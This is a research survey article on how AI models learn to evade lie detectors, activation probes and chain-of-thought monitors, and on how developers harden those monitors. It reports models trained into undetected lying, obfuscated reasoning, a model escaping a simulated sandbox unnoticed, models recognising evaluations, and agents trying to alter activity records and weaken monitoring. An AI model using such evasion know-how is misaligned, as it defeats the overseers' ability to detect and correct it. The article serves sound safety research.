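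The two methods had the same preference labels, so the labels alone can't explain the difference. Cundy and Gleave attribute it to exploration. GRPO compares several of the policy's own answers to the same question and can reinforce the one the reward model scores highest. DPO has only one pair of answers per question, which makes it hard to learn why one lie passed and another didn't. The DPO policies seem to have learned how often raters preferred lies overall, but little about which lies the detector would miss.

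These results make a low false positive rate seem less desirable in training than in use. An operator who wants few false alarms might set the rate at 0.1%, where the detector catches about 68% of lies. GRPO began to produce mostly deceptive policies near that detection rate. At a 1% false positive rate, the same detector catches about 91% of lies, and the policies stayed mostly honest. In this dataset, which has one truthful answer for every lie, the higher rate would add only about nine false alarms per thousand truthful answers. If lies were rarer, it would add more false alarms for each additional lie caught.

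### Why lying paid at a 70% detection rate

One might expect a detector that catches 70% of lies to make lying unprofitable. Under the study's rewards it does, as long as the policy can't choose its lies. Cundy and Gleave calculate the average reward for a lie from the share that the detector catches. If that share is t, the reward is

t × (−1) + (1 − t) × 2 = 2 − 3t

An honest answer earns a reward of 1. A policy that lied indiscriminately would earn an average of 2 − 3t per answer, where t is the detector's true positive rate (TPR), so it would do better than an honest one only if the detector caught fewer than a third of its lies. This threshold follows from the formula and is not an experimental result. At a TPR of 70%, the lying policy would average −0.1 per answer.

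But the policies started lying at a TPR of around 70%, more than twice the break-even point, which suggests that they had learned which lies get past the detector. If a share q of a policy's lies gets past, the average reward for lying is 3q − 1, which is more than the reward for telling the truth if q is above two-thirds. With a detector that caught 70% of the lies in the dataset, the policy would have to raise the share that got past from 30% to more than 67% for lying to earn more. The trained policies evidently did this, since they evaded the detector used in their training with very high probability.

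The calculation simplifies the experiment. In the main version, the reward model learned from raters' choices, not directly from the three rewards. This makes little difference to the conclusion, because a reward model that couldn't distinguish missed lies from caught ones would still favour lying only if the TPR was below about 0.4.

In another version, Cundy and Gleave trained the reward model directly on the rewards, which gave it clearer information about the lies that had gone undetected. This should have made it better at finding them, and the GRPO policies did become deceptive at a higher TPR, about 75%. The appendix that reports this result puts the switch in the main version at about 60%, which is somewhat lower than the figure in the main text but still far above one-third.

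### What the policies learned to write

The detector in these results always read the original model's activations, so the policies must have evaded it by writing different text. They were still lying, so they had changed their wording without behaving better.

This experiment is unusually close to keyword evasion because the detector stayed fixed and the trained policies passed it with new wording, as users do when they respell a banned word. Unlike a keyword filter, the detector read activations, but Cundy and Gleave found that it depended partly on the syntax of an answer. Its AUROC was 0.993 on the dataset's own lies, but that is weak evidence of how well it detects lies that training has selected because they pass.

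The change in wording was most obvious when the penalty for drifting was very weak (β = 0.001). The policy's answers then always followed one template, which opened with a warning and then gave a vague, hedged statement containing a few phrases from the background information. At the default of 0.1, the answers were much more varied and fluent. A person reading a few of the template answers would quickly notice that something had gone wrong, but the more fluent answers would attract less attention.

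Lies that evaded the detector could still score higher than truthful answers. Cundy and Gleave plotted the detector's scores for the GRPO policy trained at a TPR of 57%. Almost all its answers scored below the threshold used in labelling, but many scored much higher than truthful answers to the same questions. Lowering the threshold would therefore have caught many of the lies, but it would also have raised more false alarms. This makes sense because a lie earned a reward of 2 whether it scored just below the threshold or far below it.

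A lower threshold would work less well for the DPO policy. Its scores were also higher than those of the dataset's truthful answers, but because 85% of its answers were true, many of the extra alarms would be false. A higher average score can come from deception, as in the GRPO policy, or from a change in how a mostly honest model writes.

### How the penalty for drifting affects the outcome

The strength of the drift penalty, β, mattered much more when the detector caught about 70% of lies than when it caught about 90%. With the weaker detector, roughly 90% of the GRPO policy's answers were undetected lies when β was below 0.05, and the share of deceptive answers fell towards zero as β increased.

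A standard result helps explain this pattern. The policy that maximizes J multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(R/β), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. Suppose the reference model lies 10% of the time and the reward model gives every lie the same advantage over the truth. The table shows how often the best policy would lie.

| Reward for lying minus reward for truth | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
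|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 7% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 14% | 45% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 94% | over 99.9% |

With a weak penalty, the policy moves further towards whatever the reward model scores highly. Weakening the penalty therefore makes the policy more honest if the reward model scores lies slightly below the truth, but makes it lie much more if the reward model scores them slightly above. In the experiment, the reward model probably scored some lies above the truth at a TPR of 70%, and few or none at 90%. A strong penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model in both cases, which helps only if the reference model is fairly honest.

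How the reward model scores lies depends in turn on how many undetected lies its training data contains. At a TPR of 70%, the detector misses 30 of every 100 lies in that data. At 95% it misses only five, so the reward model has far fewer examples to learn from. Cundy and Gleave measured this effect in the version with clearer reward information. At a TPR of 88%, the reward model correctly scored about 35% of undetected lies, and the policy lied about a quarter of the time. At 70%, it correctly scored about 55% of them, and the policy lied about 90% of the time.

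Cundy and Gleave doubt that a modest improvement in the reward model could alone cause such a large increase in lying. The exponential in the formula may partly explain the size of the increase. In the table's middle column, raising the reward difference from −0.2 to 0.5 changes the policy from almost always being honest to almost always lying. The true relationship is more complicated, because lies differ in their wording and training may stop before it reaches the best policy.

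DPO was less sensitive to its version of the penalty. With a TPR of about 90%, its policies lied in fewer than 10% of answers even when β was extremely low. This fits the exploration explanation, because loosening the penalty does little to help a policy evade the monitor if training never tests the policy's own answers against it.

### Using the alarm as the label

Sending every flagged answer to a careful reviewer is expensive. If a monitor with a TPR of 80% and an FPR of 1% screened 60,000 lies and 60,000 truthful answers, reviewers would have to check 48,600 of them. Cundy and Gleave also tried skipping the review and giving every flagged answer a reward of −1, including the truthful ones.

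The early results were similar for true positive rates (TPRs) between 50% and 90%, and most of the policies trained at 80% to 90% were honest. But deception increased again above 90%. Reaching such a high TPR required a lower threshold, which produced many more false alarms. Each false alarm penalized a truthful answer that the detector had misclassified, which gave the reward model another example of what the detector responds to.

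In the extreme case, where the detector catches every lie but also flags many truthful answers, the best policy is to tell the truth in wording that the detector accepts. Because the model would have adapted its wording to the detector, a fall in false alarms after such training would not show that the detector had become more accurate.

Human review prevents this problem because a truthful answer keeps its reward even if the detector flags it. It doesn't help with lies that the detector misses, since no careful reviewer sees them, so Cundy and Gleave warn that their scheme never removes the incentive to lie undetected. They recommend a true positive rate above 90%, methods like DPO that limit exploration, a strong penalty for drifting from an honest model, and separate monitors kept out of training.

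### How far the results might extend

The exact TPR below which GRPO made the model deceptive probably depends on the dataset. All the training used the same dataset, and the lies the detector had to catch were much like the ones it had trained on. A developer who wants to prevent rare kinds of deception may have to train the detector on artificial examples, and its TPR on real cases could be considerably lower. A detector whose TPR seemed safely above 90% might then fall below the threshold on those cases.

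The raters in the experiment also had a fixed preference for undetected lies. Real raters would sometimes notice a lie without help, and they would care whether an answer was useful as well as pleasant. The experiment didn't model differences in quality between honest answers, which are the main reason a developer would want ordinary raters' preferences.

Larger models could make the outcome better or worse. The detector's AUROC was 0.981 on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 0.995 on one with 70 billion, so a developer could catch more lies at the same false positive rate. But Cundy and Gleave expect larger reward models to need fewer examples to learn which lies the detector misses. They ran the full training only on models with up to 8 billion parameters and found no clear effect of size.

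Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models now use very low values of β. The penalty that kept some of their policies honest might therefore be impractical for training leading models, because developers want these models to move a long way from their starting point.

### Penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning

Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found a similar effect with a monitor that read a model's chain of thought instead of its activations. They penalized the model in reinforcement learning when its written reasoning showed a plan to cheat on a task. According to Cundy and Gleave's summary, the model's reasoning changed in ways that avoided the monitor. Some cheating continued without the reasoning that would have exposed it.

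Baker's monitor affected training more directly, because its judgement entered the reward for each attempt. Cundy and Gleave's detector influenced only the labels, and careful reviewers confirmed its alarms. GRPO policies still learned to evade the detector when it missed enough lies. Putting a few steps between the detector and the policy is therefore not enough if information about missed lies still reaches the reward.

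A model can change its chain of thought more easily than its answer, because it can leave an action out of its reasoning and still take it. In March 2026, OpenAI reported in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* that leading models were poor at controlling what they wrote in their reasoning. By November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) had found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase this control. Better base models and some changes in architecture also improved the ability to solve problems without written reasoning.

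Those results don't depend on a penalty from a monitor. A developer could keep every monitor out of training and still make a model harder to monitor just by making it more capable.

### The UK AI Security Institute's findings

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitorability as how well an observer can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

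In *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, the Chinese technology news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) gives figures from the research. One test measured how hard a maths problem a model could solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. Earlier models, at best, solved problems that would take such a student about 6 minutes.

This ability makes a monitor of written reasoning less useful, because a model can do more of its work without writing it down. It also strengthens the argument for activation monitors, since the model still has to compute the answer somewhere, although a given probe might not detect it.

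AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models were better at this than earlier ones, though they still struggled to sustain it when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. Because AISI explicitly instructed the models to omit the content, the test doesn't show how often they would do so in normal use.

Another experiment used a monitor that had access to a model's actions but not its reasoning. Models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can access. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried. The rate was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for a more recent model, which AISI identified only by the code name DERWENT.

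The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try. It escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The refusals are reassuring about the model's behaviour, but they don't make the monitor better at catching the attempts that do happen. The monitor did catch nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

Monitoring a model's written reasoning along with its actions should help. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2026 conference paper, found that monitors with access to the chain of thought did better than monitors limited to actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. But that advantage could shrink if models learn to write less when there are signs that their reasoning will be read. According to 凤凰网科技, agents in OpenAI's own tests wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told about a monitor.

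Models can also recognize a test without being told. Mythos considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs in one pre-release test, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. If models behave differently when they suspect a test, a monitor may perform differently in use than it did in testing.

Developers have reported some of the same changes. Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI reported a marked decline in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. OpenAI's agents had also tried to alter records of their activity and weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their reasoning remained transparent in those cases, and METR, an independent evaluator, found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it.

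AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. It sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. But its figures compare different models rather than versions of one model trained with and without a monitor, so they can't show how much of the decline comes from training that rewards evasion rather than from greater ability.

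## Making deployed monitors harder to evade

Even if developers keep a monitor out of training, users can still reword a request until one version gets through. Developers can make this harder in several ways, and Google has published unusually detailed results on how well its own monitors perform against such attempts.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognise when a user asks for help with a cyberattack. This is difficult because a request to break into a system can closely resemble a request to secure one, and both resemble ordinary programming questions. The probes run only on the user's prompts, not on the model's replies.

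The training set was small, with 1,928 short attack prompts, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. The researchers set each probe's threshold on other prompts and tested the probe on nine datasets that differed in some way from the earlier data. Some test prompts contained hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code along with one harmful request.

To set a threshold, they minimized a weighted average of the error rates:

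Σ(weight × error rate) / Σ(weight)

The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about security. Flagging one more ordinary prompt in a hundred was therefore worthwhile only if the monitor also caught at least ten more attacks in a hundred. The low weight for security questions reflects a judgement that blocking some of them is acceptable.

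The table compares two probes and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is used as a text classifier. The mean linear probe averages its score over all tokens, and the selected probe takes the highest average within a sliding window. Jailbreaks alter a request to try to get it past a model's safety training. In the automated red teaming, a language model reworded the attacks, and the researchers checked that Gemini's answers to the new versions were still harmful.

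| Test data | Mean linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Automated red teaming missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |

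The selected probe performed well on long prompts and known jailbreaks. It missed a smaller share of the jailbreaks than of the short attacks the researchers had adapted to make them, so the changes apparently made many requests easier for the probe to detect.

Rewording was a much bigger problem. The selected probe's miss rate on the red-teaming prompts was nearly five times its rate on short attacks and about twice Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate on the same prompts. So a large text classifier did better than a small probe with access to the activations on the test closest to paraphrase.

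The mean linear probe's results probably make the selected design look better than it is, because Kramár and colleagues tuned their training settings for larger probes. On a group of unrelated datasets, their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for a standard linear classifier from earlier work.

No design was best at everything. One probe came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. That probe had about the same weighted error as the selected one, but it missed fewer of the red-teaming prompts (27.6%) and more of the known jailbreaks (11.3%). One version of MultiMax missed only 3.9% of the red-teaming prompts, but it flagged 44% of ordinary long prompts, which would make it useless in practice.

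The choice of weights also mattered a great deal. In an earlier version of the analysis, missed attacks had a weight of 1 instead of 5, and the selected probe flagged only 0.2% of ordinary short prompts but missed 69.6% of the red-teaming prompts. How easily users can evade a monitor therefore depends partly on how many false alarms its operator will accept.

Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, in which the attacker adjusts to the defence. In their early tests, however, an attacking model that was told after each attempt whether it had succeeded did no better than the same number of independent attempts. A pass-or-fail result gives an attacker much less information than the detector scores that guided the paraphrases of AI-written text.

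### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A probe is more than 10,000 times cheaper to run than a language model that classifies the same text. A cascade uses the probe for most prompts and the language model only where the probe is uncertain. It has two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

- If the probe's score is at or below τ₁, there is no alarm.
- If the score is between τ₁ and τ₂, the language model decides.
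- If the score is at or above τ₂, the alarm goes off.

To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues ranked the validation prompts by probe score and started with a cascade that sent all of them to the language model. They then let the probe decide more and more prompts, working inwards from both ends of the ranking. At each step they chose the end where skipping a call to the language model added the least error. Some steps reduced the error, because the probe was right about prompts that the language model got wrong.

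With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the cascade had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives two different figures, 8% and about 3%, for the share of prompts the cascade sent to Flash at its most accurate setting. The margins of error are wide and mostly overlap, so the evidence for lower cost is much stronger than for better accuracy.

How well a cascade resists rewording depends on how far the rewording lowers the probe's score. Suppose users reword 100 harmful requests, and 50 of them score above τ₂, 30 fall between the thresholds and 20 score below τ₁. If the language model catches 80% of the requests it receives, the cascade catches 50 + 24 = 74. A perfect language model would raise the total only to 80, because the other 20 requests never reach it. In general,

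miss rate = (share at or below τ₁) + (share between τ₁ and τ₂) × (language model's miss rate on those requests)

The cascade never passes a confident miss to the language model, because requests that score below τ₁ skip the second check. Lowering τ₁ would send more of these misses to the language model, but also many harmless requests. Suppose 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, and 200 of those score below τ₁. If the operator lowers τ₁ enough to pass on another 5% of the harmless requests, the language model has to check about 50,000 more prompts to find at most 200 harmful ones.

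A cascade can therefore catch a rewording that makes the probe uncertain but that the language model still recognises. It can probably catch many typing errors this way, since a language model can usually read through them. Indirect wording is harder to catch. Karne's softened requests moved so far towards the harmless side that many might fall below τ₁. Kramár and colleagues report the cascade's overall error but not its miss rate on reworded attacks.

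The second stage helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. Fomin's comparison of LlamaGuard with a probe is encouraging because each did better on a different kind of attack. But in a cascade, LlamaGuard would help only with requests the probe was uncertain about.

Other developers use probes in a similar way. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) was an early study of cascades that combine probes with language models. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic, also found that probes work well as a first stage. Both Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed such cascades, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*.

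OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for monitoring the company's internal traffic. Its layers are activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. OpenAI also audits current internal traffic. If such audits include traffic that raised no alarm, they can reveal misbehavior that the monitors confidently missed.

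### Asking the model to classify the input

A developer can also try to improve the activations that the probe uses. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) recommends prompted probing, in which the developer gives the model an instruction about the monitoring task and trains the probe on the resulting activations. In the study, this needed less training data than ordinary probing and worked well on new data.

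David and Fomin investigated which part of the instruction matters. They added a suffix of about 29 tokens after the user's message, telling the model to start its response by classifying the input. As in the repair for typos, the probe read the activation at the end of the suffix, which didn't affect the answer to the user. They tested each probe on datasets they had left out of its training.

The table gives averages over nine datasets of malicious prompts, with the TPR at a 1% FPR.

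| Classes named in the suffix | Llama AUROC | Llama TPR | Gemma AUROC | Gemma TPR | Qwen AUROC | Qwen TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 0.90 | 31% | 0.92 | 18% | 0.94 | 30% |
| "A" and "B" | 0.93 | 22% | 0.94 | 35% | 0.95 | 34% |
| "Malicious" and "benign" | 0.94 | 51% | 0.95 | 42% | 0.95 | 35% |

The largest gain in AUROC was about four points, on Llama. The empty labels gave about the same AUROC as the meaningful ones. Asking the model only to read the message carefully changed AUROC by less than one point on all three models, so the request to classify seems to matter more than the extra text.

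The A/B result shows that the gain doesn't depend on alarming vocabulary in the suffix. If the suffix worked because the word "malicious" put something related to attacks into the activations, replacing that word with "A" should have removed the gain, but AUROC still rose.

However, the probe may still rely on words in the user's message. If the suffix made the model's reaction to words like "exploit" easier for the probe to detect, AUROC would also rise on new datasets whose attacks used such words. Testing whether the suffix reduces reliance on trigger words would require comparing original and paraphrased versions of the same requests, or harmful and harmless requests with the same vocabulary, and David and Fomin made neither comparison. They also point out that Wang and colleagues found probes relying on instruction patterns, and that the suffix is itself such a pattern.

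The meaningful labels matter much more at a strict threshold. On Llama, the probe caught 51% of malicious prompts with the labels "malicious" and "benign" but only 22% with "A" and "B", which was worse than with no suffix. David and Fomin consider the size of this difference uncertain, but they recommend the meaningful labels, which did better on all nine datasets.

Even with the best suffix, the probe on every model missed more than half of the prompts in WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreaks. The meaningful labels raised the TPR from 18% to 43% on Llama, from 8% to 35% on Gemma and from 12% to 19% on Qwen.

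The researchers found a possible reason for the improvement on Gemma. For each dataset, they calculated the direction that separated malicious from harmless prompts. Adding a classification suffix raised the average cosine between these directions from 0.18 (nearly at right angles) to 0.90 (nearly aligned), so a probe trained on some datasets would work better on others. This doesn't explain the gain on Llama, where a direction calculated from some datasets already worked well on the others without a suffix.

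A suffix can also be combined with probes that read every token, such as attention probes and MultiMax. Adding one raised AUROC by an average of 0.4 to 4.5 points, depending on the model and the probe. The best wording varied between probe designs, so a developer would have to test the suffix and the probe together.

### More varied training data

Kramár and colleagues found that an attention probe missed 87.9% of the attacks in long prompts when trained without long prompts, and 1.3% when they were added to the training data. Training with the added data took 22 times the computing resources, mainly because the activations no longer fitted into the processors' memory. The selected probe's design gave nearly the same result on long prompts without the added data.

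Training on long prompts helped much less against other kinds of attack. The attention probe's miss rate on the red-teaming prompts fell only from 43.4% to 35.5%. To make a probe handle rewording, a developer probably needs to include rewording in the training data. David and colleagues took this approach with typing errors and had partial success.

Alfano and colleagues used far more data. They trained a probe for Reflection AI's language model Beam on about a million labelled passages from sessions in which AI agents carried out computer tasks. Detection was still improving at that dataset size. With thresholds meant to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for the open model Kimi K3 used as a text monitor. However, Kimi K3 was a general-purpose model without the probe's specialised training for this task.

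The source of the data mattered as well as the amount. At a stricter setting, meant to flag at most 1% of harmless sessions, the probe detected 92% of the harmful sessions the researchers had generated artificially but only 73% of those from real deployments. A developer who tested only on artificial sessions would have overestimated how many harmful sessions the probe would detect in real use.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed an automated attacker's recorded attempts to get past Beam's existing safeguards. Without the probe, 8.27% of the attempts succeeded. With it, 0.56% succeeded without raising an alarm. Of the 88 harmful tasks, the number with at least one unflagged success fell from 77 to 16. These results are strong, but the attacker had never received feedback from the probe, and one that could adjust to it might do better.

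### Hard negatives

Hard negatives are harmless training examples that closely resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how a famous data breach happened. In the earlier toy example, the harmless prompts containing the cue are hard negatives, and training on them shifts a probe's weight towards meaning.

Kramár and colleagues list hard negatives among their training data but don't count them separately in their breakdown of it. The selected probe still flagged 6.7% of short, harmless security questions, about ten times its rate on ordinary short prompts. The researchers didn't train a version without hard negatives, so their results don't show how much these examples helped.

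The best evidence for hard negatives is that Schwarz's matched pairs made classifiers much better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones on the same topic.

Alfano and colleagues made a related comparison by training probes with either one label for a whole session or a separate label for each passage. Separate labels turn the harmless parts of a harmful session, such as a refusal, into hard negatives, which are examples of harmless text on a harmful topic. In one pair of probes, separate labels raised the score for finding harmful requests from 0.64 to 0.90 on a version of AUROC that covers only false positive rates up to 10%. The score for recognising that a session contained any harm fell from 0.96 to 0.95. Separate labels also mark which passages are harmful, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the hard negatives.

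A session's topic still affected the final probe, which flagged 21% of the harmless passages in harmful sessions but only 0.8% of those in harmless sessions. Some of the difference probably comes from labelling errors, since many of the flagged passages looked harmful when the researchers read them.

Hard negatives mainly reduce false alarms, which can indirectly help against evasion by letting the operator lower the threshold. But hard negatives could also make evasion easier if the probe learns that a professional tone means a request is harmless. To prevent this, the training data also needs harmful requests without the usual cues. There seems to be no published 2026 experiment that adds or removes hard negatives and measures how many paraphrased attacks an activation monitor then misses.

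### Retraining after the model changes

A probe's weights apply to one model's activations, so a new model may need a new probe. Alfano and colleagues built their probe only for Beam and leave open whether it would transfer to other deployed systems.

The developer can reuse the training texts but has to run them through the new model to obtain new activations. This means processing a few thousand prompts for a training set like Google's and 2.1 billion tokens for the Beam probe.

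A monitor might not need full retraining after a small update to the model. Tsatsos found that linear probes can transfer from a base model to a distilled one, which has been trained further on another model's output. Cooney and colleagues found, less encouragingly, that an established lie detector's old threshold no longer worked on models with secrets trained into them. But those models also told a different kind of lie from the prompted models, so the change in the model may not be the only cause.

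None of these studies measured whether an update made a monitor easier to evade by paraphrase, or whether retraining reversed the effect, and no other test of this seems to have been published in 2026. A developer could run one by keeping a fixed set of original and paraphrased attacks and measuring the TPR on both after every update. They would need to reset the threshold before each measurement, because an overall shift in scores could look like a change in resistance to paraphrase.

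### A monitor kept out of training

A separate monitor that has no influence on training can help to show whether a fall in alarms reflects better behaviour or learned avoidance.

Suppose a model lies in 40% of its answers and two monitors each catch 80% of the lies. Ignoring false alarms, each monitor flags 32% of answers. The developer then trains the model with a penalty for alarms from the first monitor only. After training, the first monitor flags 4% of answers and the second flags 28%. If the second monitor still catches 80% of lies, the model is lying in about 35% of its answers, and most of the drop in the first monitor's alarms comes from the model evading it. If both monitors flagged only 4%, the model might have become honest, or it might have learned to write lies that neither monitor catches.

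The check therefore works only if the monitors rely on different evidence. Evasion learned against some AI-text detectors also worked against others, but not against one that compared writing style. Two linear probes trained on the same examples and reading the same layer would probably share many weaknesses, so evading one might mean evading the other.

Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping separate monitors out of training, and OpenAI's description of its internal system has a section on monitoring agents without encouraging them to evade the monitors. But no published experiment seems to show how reliably a held-out activation monitor reveals that a model has learned to avoid detection.

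A held-out monitor would also be useful to developers who do penalize alarms. According to a February 2026 summary on the *All Publications* page of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, a strong enough penalty for drifting from the original model can prevent both kinds of avoidance, in the model's text and in its activations. Developers would still need to check that the penalty was strong enough.

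Alfano and colleagues hope to use probes during training to track harmful behaviour and possibly as a training signal. They consider it an open question whether probes can withstand deliberate evasion, especially if training optimizes the probes' scores. A probe used as a training signal can't also safely track harmful behaviour, because its readings become less trustworthy once the model learns from them.

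The same problem arises when developers optimize the monitor instead of the model. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to generate about 2,500 probe designs and select among them by validation error. The designs improved less on the test data than the validation results suggested, partly because the search had favored designs that scored well by chance. They advise tracking measures that the search doesn't optimize.

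A held-out monitor can lose its independence even if its score never enters the reward. If a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one that raises the fewest alarms on that monitor, the choice favours both versions that behave better and versions that happen to evade the monitor. To check the chosen version, the developer then needs evidence that played no part in the choice, such as another monitor or a careful human review of answers that raised no alarm.
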